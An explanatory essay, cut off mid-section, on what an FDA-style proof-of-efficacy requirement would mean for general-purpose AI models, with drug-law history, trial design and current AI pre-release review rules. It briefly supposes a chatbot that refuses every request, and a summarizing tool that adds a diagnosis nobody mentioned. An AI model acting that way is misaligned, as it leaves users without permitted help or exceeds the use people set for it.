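# Proving efficacy before deployment: what it could mean for general-purpose AI models

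## What proof of efficacy means for drugs and devices

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has approved it. To win approval, the company must show that the drug works for the condition on its label. Makers of general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, face no such rule. These models can write, translate, program and answer questions, and companies release them without settling on one use. People who think about regulating AI often look to the FDA for a precedent, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted in *Safe before sale* (2023). If a law required the same kind of proof for a general-purpose model, what would its maker have to show?

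Efficacy means that a product causes a stated benefit, compared with a stated alternative, under the conditions of a study. Effectiveness is the benefit under ordinary conditions of use, where patients forget doses and doctors prescribe to people whom trials would have excluded. US statutes do not make this distinction and use "effectiveness" for what controlled trials establish. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the agency's short history of the subject, instead calls a drug's impact in a trial setting its efficacy.

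All drugs have adverse effects, so FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on the label, as it explains in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies. A drug that causes severe nausea and hair loss may be safe for treating leukaemia but unsafe for treating headaches. Judging a drug safe therefore requires some estimate of its benefits.

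### How US law came to require it

Before 1938 the federal government had little power to act against medicines that didn't work. The Supreme Court held in 1911 that the existing food and drug law did not cover false claims of a cure, and Congress responded by banning such claims only when the seller intended to defraud. Junod describes the case of Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that was still sold as a diabetes cure in the 1930s, when doctors already had insulin. FDA seized it and charged its maker with fraud. The maker produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched a sample of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on the market.

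The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed a mass poisoning that killed more than 100 people. A company had dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a chemical related to antifreeze and sold the mixture without testing it on animals or people. The new act required companies to send FDA evidence of safety before marketing a drug, but they could begin sales if the agency did not respond within 60 days. The act did not formally require evidence of efficacy, but officials kept many worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes off the market by ruling them "unsafe". FDA later stated openly that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective.

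The efficacy requirement dates from 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1958, mainly about prices, and the companies defended their prices by pointing to the cost of research, which drew attention to the research itself. William Goodrich, FDA's chief counsel at the time, later recalled that a company physician would hand samples to local doctors, and the company would submit the letter that came back, reporting that eight patients had got along fine. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were almost impossible to find.

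The legislation was stuck until thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, was found to cause severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide toll above 10,000. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had held up the American application, but the sponsor had sent samples to doctors, and about 20,000 US patients had taken the drug. Kelsey recalled that opposition to new drug laws disappeared almost immediately.

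Thalidomide is a weak argument for efficacy testing, though people often cite it as one. The drug was harmful because it was toxic, and Kelsey kept it off the US market with powers that dated from 1938. The arguments for requiring proof of efficacy came from the hearings, and the requirement got enough votes to pass because of the disaster.

Under the 1962 amendments, FDA must refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of the effect its maker claims. Title 21 of the U.S. Code defines the phrase as "evidence consisting of adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label, under the conditions of use given there. The standard is modest in some respects. Junod points out that Congress passed over stronger legal terms, such as "preponderance of evidence",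 and that a new drug need not be better than the drugs already on sale. But the standard is strict about the kind of evidence required, and letters from satisfied doctors no longer counted, however many a company could collect. Companies also could no longer treat the agency's silence as permission to sell a drug.

Congress also applied the new standard to drugs that FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938 on safety alone. Thirty expert panels rated each claim made for these drugs. One panel found no proof that citrus bioflavonoids, which companies sold to stop bleeding from fragile capillaries, were efficacious for any medical use. The seller that sued over the matter submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. Companies could ask for a hearing before FDA withdrew a drug. By the end of 1971, the agency had decided dozens of these requests and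 had never found the company's data good enough to justify a hearing, even though the drugs had been sold for years.

Medical devices came under a looser standard than drugs in 1976. The U.S. Code requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective for the people and conditions of use that the seller names. FDA judges this by weighing the probable benefit against the probable risk of injury or illness. As with drugs, the evidence normally comes from well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones "where appropriate", but FDA may accept other "valid scientific evidence" if experts could fairly conclude from it that the device is effective. FDA must also consider whether controls after sale could reduce the data it needs beforehand. Many devices take an even shorter route, called clearance, by being substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale.

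### The parts of a trial

Drug companies test a drug on animals first and then on people, in phases. In phase 1, investigators give the drug to a small group to find tolerable doses. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in patients, and in phase 3, they run the larger and longer trials that approval usually depends on. Phase 4 comes after approval. FDA estimates that only 25 to 30 percent of drugs get past phase 3. Companies pay for phase 3 only when the earlier results look good, so good early results are evidently a poor guide to whether a drug will get through it.

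An endpoint is the outcome, fixed in advance, by which investigators judge whether a product worked. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a shared glossary for US medical research, calls for a precise variable, typically with the type of assessment, its timing and the tools used, so "patients got better" is too vague. FDA prefers clinical endpoints, which reflect how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint replaces a clinical endpoint because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied FDA as a model for AI policy, gives the example of tumour size, which doctors can measure long before they know whether a cancer will go into remission. A company that relies on a surrogate has to justify its link to the clinical outcome.

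The comparator is what the product is tested against: a placebo, no treatment, another dose, an existing drug or, in some cases, records of earlier patients. A drug that beats a placebo may not beat the best available drug. Some trials aim only to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. FDA warns that such a result could mean that both drugs worked in the trial or that neither did, and the trial alone cannot show which. The result therefore supports the new drug's efficacy only if the old drug has a record of large and consistent effects.

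Randomization assigns patients to the product or the comparator by chance. When doctors choose, they tend to give a new treatment to their healthier patients, which makes the treatment look better than it is. Blinding, where the design allows it, keeps patients and researchers from knowing who got which, so that their hopes do not bias the results.

Prespecification means writing down the main endpoint and the analysis before seeing the data. Without it, the maker of a drug that does nothing could often report a success by choosing the endpoint afterwards. If the maker measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 2.5 percent chance of a falsely favourable result, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent.

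How many trials should it take? FDA long read the 1962 wording as a demand for two, as STAT recounts in *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, and Congress made clear in the 1990s that one trial with confirmatory evidence could be enough. The reason for wanting a second is arithmetic. If a share p of the drugs that reach a trial really work, the trial detects a working drug with probability w, and a useless drug passes with probability α, then the share of successes that are false is

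(1 − p)α / [(1 − p)α + pw].

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and each trial has a 90 percent chance of passing a drug that works (w) and a 2.5 percent chance of passing one that doesn't (α). On average, 90 of the working drugs and about 22 of the 900 useless ones will pass, so about one in five of the drugs that pass is useless. If those drugs go through a second independent trial, an average of 81 working drugs and fewer than one useless drug will pass again. If half of the candidates work, less than 3 percent of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless.

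In February 2026, FDA's two top officials on the matter announced that a single trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. In Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026), former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Under the June draft guidance, confirmatory evidence can come from trials in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. In terms of the formula, such evidence is a reason to believe that p is high; where p is low, FDA may want a stricter α. The statute has not changed (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026), but practice had shifted well before the announcement. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind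 a new drug was one. The FDA standard is therefore still changing, which matters for using it as a model for AI, although every revision since 1962 has kept the requirement of a controlled comparison.

### The form of an efficacy claim

Put together, these pieces give a sentence with six places to fill:

**Version V, used by people P for use U, improves outcome O by at least d compared with C.**

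Drug law constrains each of these variables. An applicant must give FDA the drug's full composition and describe how it makes the drug, which fixes V. The label sets P and U. The trial's endpoint is O and its comparator is C. A large enough trial can detect a trivial effect, so FDA also considers whether d is big enough to matter to patients. It may accept a very small effect if the outcome is survival.

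The antibiotic streptomycin provides an example of a completed efficacy claim. After the Second World War, Britain could not afford enough of it to treat everyone with tuberculosis, and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues used the shortage to justify assigning patients at random. The trial was not double-blind because the researchers did not want to give the control group dummy injections. Britain's Medical Research Council published the results in 1948. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received streptomycin and bed rest had died (7 percent), compared with 14 of the 52 who received bed rest alone (27 percent).

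The difference is about 20 percentage points, but with so few patients, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 34 points. The trial therefore supports the claim for a d of 5 points but does not quite establish it for a d of 10. It also supports no claim about what happens after six months. Junod writes that Hill showed conclusively that streptomycin could cure tuberculosis. That overstates the result, because in most of the treated patients whom the researchers checked, the bacteria had become resistant to the drug.

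| Place | Streptomycin, 1948 | "This chatbot is useful" |
|---|---|---|
| V: version | Streptomycin, 2 grams a day by injection for about four months | A product name, with no version |
| P: people | Young adults with acute tuberculosis in both lungs | Empty |
| U: use | Treating that disease, alongside bed rest | Empty |
| O: outcome | Death within six months | "Useful", with no measure |
| d: smallest gain | About 6 percentage points, at the cautious end | Empty |
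| C: comparator | Bed rest alone | Empty |

The claim about the chatbot may well be true, and millions of people would say it of one product or another. But the people who wrote letters about Banbar said the same, and an investigator could not test the claim as worded. Even if it named a use, the investigator would still have to choose an endpoint and a comparator. A student who uses a chatbot for homework may finish sooner but learn less, so "helps with homework" could pass on one endpoint and fail on another. The result could also depend on whether the chatbot is compared with a search engine, a tutor, last year's model or nothing.

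AI developers do publish numbers, most often benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. It might be a few thousand exam questions, scored by the percentage each model gets right. A benchmark score usually comes with a definite V and another model as C. But P is still empty because the test involves no users, and whether the score can serve as O depends on how well it tracks something users care about.

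A seller could fill all six places by narrowing the claim. For example, a trial could test whether the March version of a model, used by newly hired support staff to answer billing questions, cuts the average time to resolve a complaint by at least 10 percent compared with the company's existing search tool. FDA can work with claims this narrow because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute observed, medical devices are not general-purpose, and the agency judges their safety and efficacy in narrow contexts. The maker of a general-purpose model sells it for billing support, homework help and many other uses at once, usually without naming any of them as the intended use.

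## Safety, capability and efficacy as three different questions

Testing a general-purpose model before release can mean finding out whether it can do harm (safety), what it can do (capability), or whether people are better off for using it (efficacy). AI developers and governments already run tests before release, but most of them do not measure efficacy.

A capability test measures how well a model does a set task, usually with instructions written by a specialist. It requires a model version and a score, but not ordinary users or evidence of how they would have managed without the model. Safety testers look for ways a model could cause harm through misuse or malfunction, especially in the worst case. To test efficacy, an investigator has to find out what happens to typical users and compare their results with those of people who use something else or nothing.

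The same skill can produce very different results in these tests. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of hard problem once in 100 independent tries. An attacker trying to break into a computer can run the model 300 times and see whether any attempt works. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A patient who asks once for a diagnosis has a 1 percent chance of getting the right one, and asking 300 times would hardly help because the patient couldn't tell which answer was right.

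### Where the questions overlap

A chatbot that refused every request would pass any test for dangerous answers. It would be safe but useless, and users would soon notice and go elsewhere. Customers of Banbar, a sham diabetes remedy, did not notice that it didn't work. Banbar itself was unlikely to kill them, but going without insulin could. So a useless product is safe only as long as people don't give up something better for it.

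A model can also be capable and still not help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that specialists write the questions in many biology benchmarks, using technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer, and even with a right answer still has to carry out the instructions. Testing the model alone cannot show whether a novice can do these things, however many questions the testers add.

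When a diagnostic tool misses a disease, its failure to work is itself the harm. Suppose an AI tool finds 80 of every 100 cancers on scans. If it replaces radiologists who would have found 90, 10 more patients go undiagnosed. In a region with no radiologists, the same tool finds 80 cancers that would otherwise have been missed. Its capability is the same in both cases, but whether it is safe and whether it works depend on what it is compared with. A single trial that counted both missed cancers and false alarms could largely answer both questions.

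That is close to the usual situation with drugs, and it is why FDA officials could call a worthless cancer treatment "unsafe". But it does not apply to every harm from AI. When someone uses a model to attack a third party, the model does harm because it works, so evidence that it helps its users is not reassuring and may be the reason to worry. Pre-release reviews of AI models concentrate on harms of this kind.

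### What reviews before release ask for

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was studying a process by which new AI models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The comparison fits the 1938 drug law, which required proof of safety, better than the present law, which also requires proof that the drug works. Hassett was talking about models that could expose weaknesses in computer networks. A month earlier, Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit security flaws in software (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*).

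*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners; an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models, so it does not set up an equivalent of the FDA for AI.

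The order therefore uses a capability test to decide which models need a safety review. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) defends the choice of cybersecurity as unusually testable, since a model either exploits a vulnerability or it doesn't. That is a good reason to base a threshold on cybersecurity, but the test still measures capability. The damage attackers could do with the model also depends on how fast defenders repair their systems.

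The benchmark also does not measure benefit, although the order assumes there is one. Another clause directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The skill that makes a model dangerous is also the reason for giving it to a hospital, but the order does not require evidence that the model makes a hospital more secure.

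The arrangement has been less voluntary in practice than on paper. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public and restored them on July 1. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration allowed a broad launch in July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this amounts to licensing, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026). These two cases show that officials can hold up a release, but not that they have a settled procedure for doing so. There is no report that officials asked in either case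 whether users would benefit.

The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who described the framework, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework after a nonprofit had sued for them. The framework could include a clause about benefits, but every reported detail concerns capability or danger.

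The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes binding duties. The maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, including the tasks the model is meant to perform and the results of its evaluations. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A maker can meet these duties with capability scores and risk assessments, without showing that anyone does the listed tasks better with the model.

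California's SB 53 comes closest to the language of drug law. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and their developers must publish a transparency report by the time of release. The report can form part of a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and how the company tested it. The required contents sort easily under the three questions:

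- **Capability:** the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces. These are descriptions, and the law asks for no test scores.
- **Safety:** any general restrictions on use and, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part that outside evaluators played. A catastrophic risk is one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, in specified ways such as help with a biological weapon.
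- **Efficacy:** nothing. The nearest item is a statement of "the intended uses of the frontier model".

Under drug law, a company must prove that its drug works for each use it names. Under SB 53, a developer names its model's uses but does not have to prove that the model works for them. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but not about how useful the model is. Many developers add benchmark scores to their system cards, but these are further evidence of capability.

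New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of its text with text from California's SB 53. The final version requires safety plans, transparency reports and disclosure of incidents, but omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts. The text from the New York State Senate says the legislature's aim is transparency and due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". SB 53 also inspired a similar law in Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI changes so fast that legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may act too late, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence about risks that can inform later policy.

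Current federal proposals would go further in the same direction. In September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text. In December the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Neither proposal, as its backers have described it, includes a test of benefit.

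### A trial of benefit, run to measure danger

Answering some safety questions requires measuring how much a model helps. Biosecurity researchers want to know whether a chatbot could enable a beginner to make a virus, and a high score on a virology exam is not enough to tell them. Hong and colleagues therefore ran what was in effect an efficacy trial, in which evidence that the model helped would be a safety concern.

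In the summer of 2025, researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff set goals but gave no technical instruction. Participants knew which group they were in, but the people assessing their samples did not.

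The main endpoint, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the models' effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

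Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. They chose that analysis after the trial, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for another trial than as a finding.

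The participants' experience at least partly fits a model that is capable but unhelpful. The researchers had picked the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. But in the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

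The trial was designed to assess safety, but it included most of the elements of an efficacy claim: the people (novices), the use (a set of laboratory tasks), the outcome (completing three of them) and the comparator (the internet without AI). SB 53 implies a similar comparator, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in much the same form from another public source.

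The trial's purpose does affect whether failing to find a difference helps or hurts the company running it. A drug company whose trial is too small will probably fail to prove efficacy, so it has a reason to make the trial larger. A developer that wanted to show that its model doesn't help attackers would have a reason to keep the trial small, since a small trial will seldom find a significant difference. A regulator using such trials as safety evidence would have to set a limit on how much help is tolerable and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. If the limit were a doubling of success, this trial would not have met this requirement.

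Hong and colleagues showed that a randomized trial of general-purpose models is feasible even for difficult physical work. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The trial's main weakness was its small size. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need roughly 350 people per group, more than four times as many. A trial of an easier task, such as answering billing questions, would need fewer people if more of them succeeded.

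The other difficulty was that the models changed during the trial and after it. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and AI developers have released several generations of models since the trial began. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to both. Participants could also switch between companies at any time. The trial therefore estimated the effect of access to the models three companies offered that summer, and we cannot attribute its result to a single version of one model.

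## What product and what use an efficacy claim would be about

An efficacy claim needs both a fixed product and a clear use. The trial of AI help for laboratory novices had a clear use but no fixed product. A company about to release a general-purpose model usually knows which version it is releasing but has not settled on a use. Drug and device law starts with the use, which determines what evidence FDA will ask for and, for many products, whether FDA regulates them at all.

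### How FDA determines intended use

The US federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) ties a device's intended use to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its label. FDA infers that intent from evidence such as the product's labelling, advertising and design, the company's other statements, and the circumstances in which the company distributes the product. It does not have to accept the company's own account of its intent. If one company sells a wristband for tracking runs and another sells the same wristband for detecting irregular heartbeats, only the second company is selling a medical device.

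Before a device goes on sale, FDA usually determines its intended use from the company's application, especially the draft label, according to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017). Once the device is on the market, FDA can consider much more. Under the current rule, it can establish an intended use without any promotional claim, according to Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021).

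National Law Review describes off-label use as use for a purpose that the maker neither labels nor advertises. A doctor uses a drug off-label by prescribing it for migraine when FDA has approved it only for epilepsy. Doctors may generally do this, and the maker's knowledge of it does not by itself give the drug a new intended use. But the maker's proof of efficacy covers only epilepsy, so the migraine patient depends on the doctor's judgment. Much of what people do with a general-purpose model is off-label in this sense, although the model has no label and usually no professional judges whether the use is appropriate.

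An AI developer that claims only that its model is a helpful assistant has no particular effect to prove. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) accepts that foundation models, its term for models that can serve many tasks, generally have no intended use as medical devices. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on a foundation model gives it such a use and has to supply the evidence. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would keep this division. A developer could file information about its model with the agency, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorize the model for any device use.

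On paper, a developer cannot avoid device regulation simply by not advertising a medical use, because the rule lets FDA consider a company's knowledge that people use its product that way. The exception for off-label prescribing protects companies whose devices FDA has already authorized or exempted from review, and it covers only use by health care providers. Chatbot developers know that people ask about their health. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of the people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. FDA therefore has an argument for treating some chatbots as devices, but in practice commercial chatbots remain outside its oversight. Even if FDA made the argument and won, it would gain authority only over medical uses, and no agency requires proof that a model helps with homework or billing.

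A model can go beyond its stated use. The FDA gives the example of a tool that summarizes a doctor's conversation with a patient. If the tool adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it has gone from summarizing to diagnosing, even though its maker never intended that.

### What counts as one product

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the conditions that make "approval regulation" workable. Under such a system, a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may release it. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the companies, measure the risks with tests, see whether companies run those tests, and notice anyone who develops or sells a product without permission. It helps if the industry is small enough to watch and if professions such as medicine enforce their own standards.

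For drugs, the identifiable product is the molecule. Every patient in the streptomycin group of the 1948 trial received the same compound, so the researchers could combine their results. Carpenter and Ezell similarly argue that a regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of hip implant patients only if both the implants and the experiences are similar enough to compare.

Carpenter and Ezell were writing mainly about catastrophic risks from AI. They thought the greatest obstacles were enforcement and the lack of established indicators for such risks, but they allowed that AI might meet the conditions later. Efficacy is easier to study in one respect. People use models for ordinary tasks all the time, so an investigator can collect thousands of successes and failures, which nobody can do for catastrophes. But identifying the product is no easier, as four versions of what looks like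 the same model show.

A **base model** is the network after its main training but before the developer teaches it to follow instructions. It consists largely of a file of numbers, called weights, and a regulator could check that two copies match exactly. But few people use a model in this form, so there is little benefit to measure.

**Fine-tuning** means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights. A regulator could identify the new file as easily as the original, but anyone who has the weights can make another version, and reviewing each one separately could soon become unmanageable. Results from the original model may not apply to a fine-tuned version. For example, a model fine-tuned on a company's billing records might get better at billing questions and worse at everything else. FDA notes that fine-tuning may even determine a medical product's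 intended use.

A developer who gives a model tools, such as web search or access to customer records, changes the product without changing the model's weights. With access to a customer's bill, for example, a model may resolve a complaint that it otherwise could not. An efficacy claim would therefore have to cover the model and its tools together, even though different companies may run them and update them on different schedules.

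The hardest case is a new **system prompt**, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. An employee can rewrite it in minutes. Suppose a trial finds that students learn more from a chatbot whose system prompt tells it to give hints instead of answers. If the company deletes that instruction, the model's weights stay the same, but the trial no longer supports the efficacy claim. Treating every new prompt as a new product would require a company to provide new evidence even after correcting a typo, but ignoring prompts would let it prove the efficacy of one product and sell another.

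Frequent updates also divide a trial's data among versions of the model. A trial might recruit 700 people, about the number the laboratory study would have needed to reliably detect a doubling of success. If it recruits 100 people a month and the developer updates the model monthly, there will be 100 people on each of seven versions. A separate estimate for each version would have a margin of error about 2.6 times (the square root of seven) as wide as an estimate from all 700. Pooling the results restores the precision but gives an average over seven products, six of which the developer no longer sells.

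### Approving changes in advance

Device law already sets out when a changed product needs new evidence. A company must generally return to FDA if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if the change substantially alters its intended use. For software that improves often, this could mean a new application for every important update. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that companies can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes so that FDA can review them along with the original device.

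In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), FDA asks companies for three documents: a description of the planned changes, a modification protocol, and an impact assessment that weighs the benefits and risks. The protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change and what result it must reach. If a change fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record it and leave the device as it was. A company that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

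The protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing only with the previous version would let small losses add up. If a tool starts at 90 percent accuracy and each update is allowed to be one point worse than the version before it, ten updates could bring it down to 80 percent without any of them failing the comparison.

Such a plan could cover some changes to a general-purpose model, such as a corrected system prompt or a faster search tool, but it would not easily cover a new generation of the model. FDA wants a limited number of specific, testable changes, and the law requires the device to stay within its intended use. A new generation behaves differently on almost every task, and its developer cannot list the differences before training it. Retesting is also harder. A company can rerun an image-reading tool on stored scans overnight,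 but it may have to recruit participants again to find out whether a new chatbot still helps people work better.

Companies that build devices on someone else's model have even less control. FDA warned in its 2024 paper that a change in the underlying model could affect the device's performance or even its intended use, and the device maker may know little about the change. The device maker could reduce this risk by contracting for a fixed version, but it would then miss later improvements.

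### Four ways to define the claim

Once a regulator has settled which version of a model it is judging, it still has to decide which uses the claim covers. The approach closest to drug law is **a separate claim for each use**. Each claim is clear, and customers can look up the one that matters to them. But there is no natural list of uses. A single use could be writing, writing cover letters, or writing cover letters in a second language. At 700 people per trial, proving 50 uses would take 35,000 participants for each version of the model.

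Separate efficacy claims for each use also do not cover the uses left out, and users can ask a chatbot for anything. A developer that had proved efficacy for one use would in effect be selling the model for all the others too. Drugs can also be used for purposes for which they have not been proved effective, but a doctor has to prescribe them. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulation depends on this professional control, and that comparable institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

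A regulator could instead require **an average benefit, weighted by actual usage**. If each use i makes up a share sᵢ of all tasks and has an effect eᵢ, the average effect is the sum of sᵢ × eᵢ. This example uses invented numbers, with effects in minutes saved per task:

| Use | Minutes saved per task | Share of tasks at launch | Share six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | +10 | 50% | 40% |
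| Summarizing reports | −5 | 30% | 30% |
| Checking contracts | −15 | 20% | 30% |
| **Weighted average** | | **+0.5 minutes** | **−2 minutes** |

At launch the average is 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = +0.5 minutes, so the model passes. Six months later more people are using it to check contracts, so the average falls to −2 minutes and the model fails. The model has not changed, and people who draft letters with it still save ten minutes each time. If reports stay at 30 percent of tasks, the average turns negative once letters fall below 48 percent, only two points under their share at launch.

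A positive average also hides the people who lose time, who at launch are the users behind half of all tasks. Averaging requires a common unit, too. Minutes work for office tasks, but someone would have to decide how many minutes a correct diagnosis or a lesson learned is worth. The developer also does not know before release what share of use each task will make up. It could use the shares from the previous model, but a new ability may attract new uses.

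**A minimum standard for every major use** would prevent gains in one use from offsetting losses in another. If the rule were that no use that makes up at least 10 percent of tasks may slow people down, the invented model would fail both at launch and six months later. But a developer could avoid the rule by dividing contract checking into several smaller categories, each below 10 percent. The threshold would also exclude questions about overdoses if they made up a tiny share of tasks, even though they might matter more than all the letters. A good model could also fail by chance. If a use that truly meets the standard has a 90 percent chance of passing its trial, a model that meets the standard in ten uses has only a 35 percent chance of passing all ten trials (0.9¹⁰).

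The last option is to require **proof only for advertised uses**. This is the easiest to apply, since the company supplies the list, and it would catch a developer that promises better grades without evidence. But it misses every use the company does not mention, however common, and it encourages vague claims. A developer could replace the promise of better grades with a claim that its model "helps you learn", and could be just as vague in the statement of intended uses that California's SB 53 requires.

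Proving efficacy for advertised uses looks like the most workable basis for a decision before release, because it requires neither a complete list of uses nor a forecast of how people will divide their time among them. A regulator could add a minimum standard for uses that were common with the previous model. That would cover much of what the advertising leaves out, but not uses that appear only after release.

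### UpDoc, a case with a defined use

The problem is much smaller when a company builds one narrow product on a language model. On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281), an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin (FDA, 2025). The company announced the clearance six months later and, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), described UpDoc as the first software cleared as a medical device whose language models interact directly with patients.

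FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* specifies who UpDoc is for and how it is used. It is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes, and people with type 1 should not use it. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and can do so by voice or text. The software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. By default, it cannot change a dose by more than 20 percent. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

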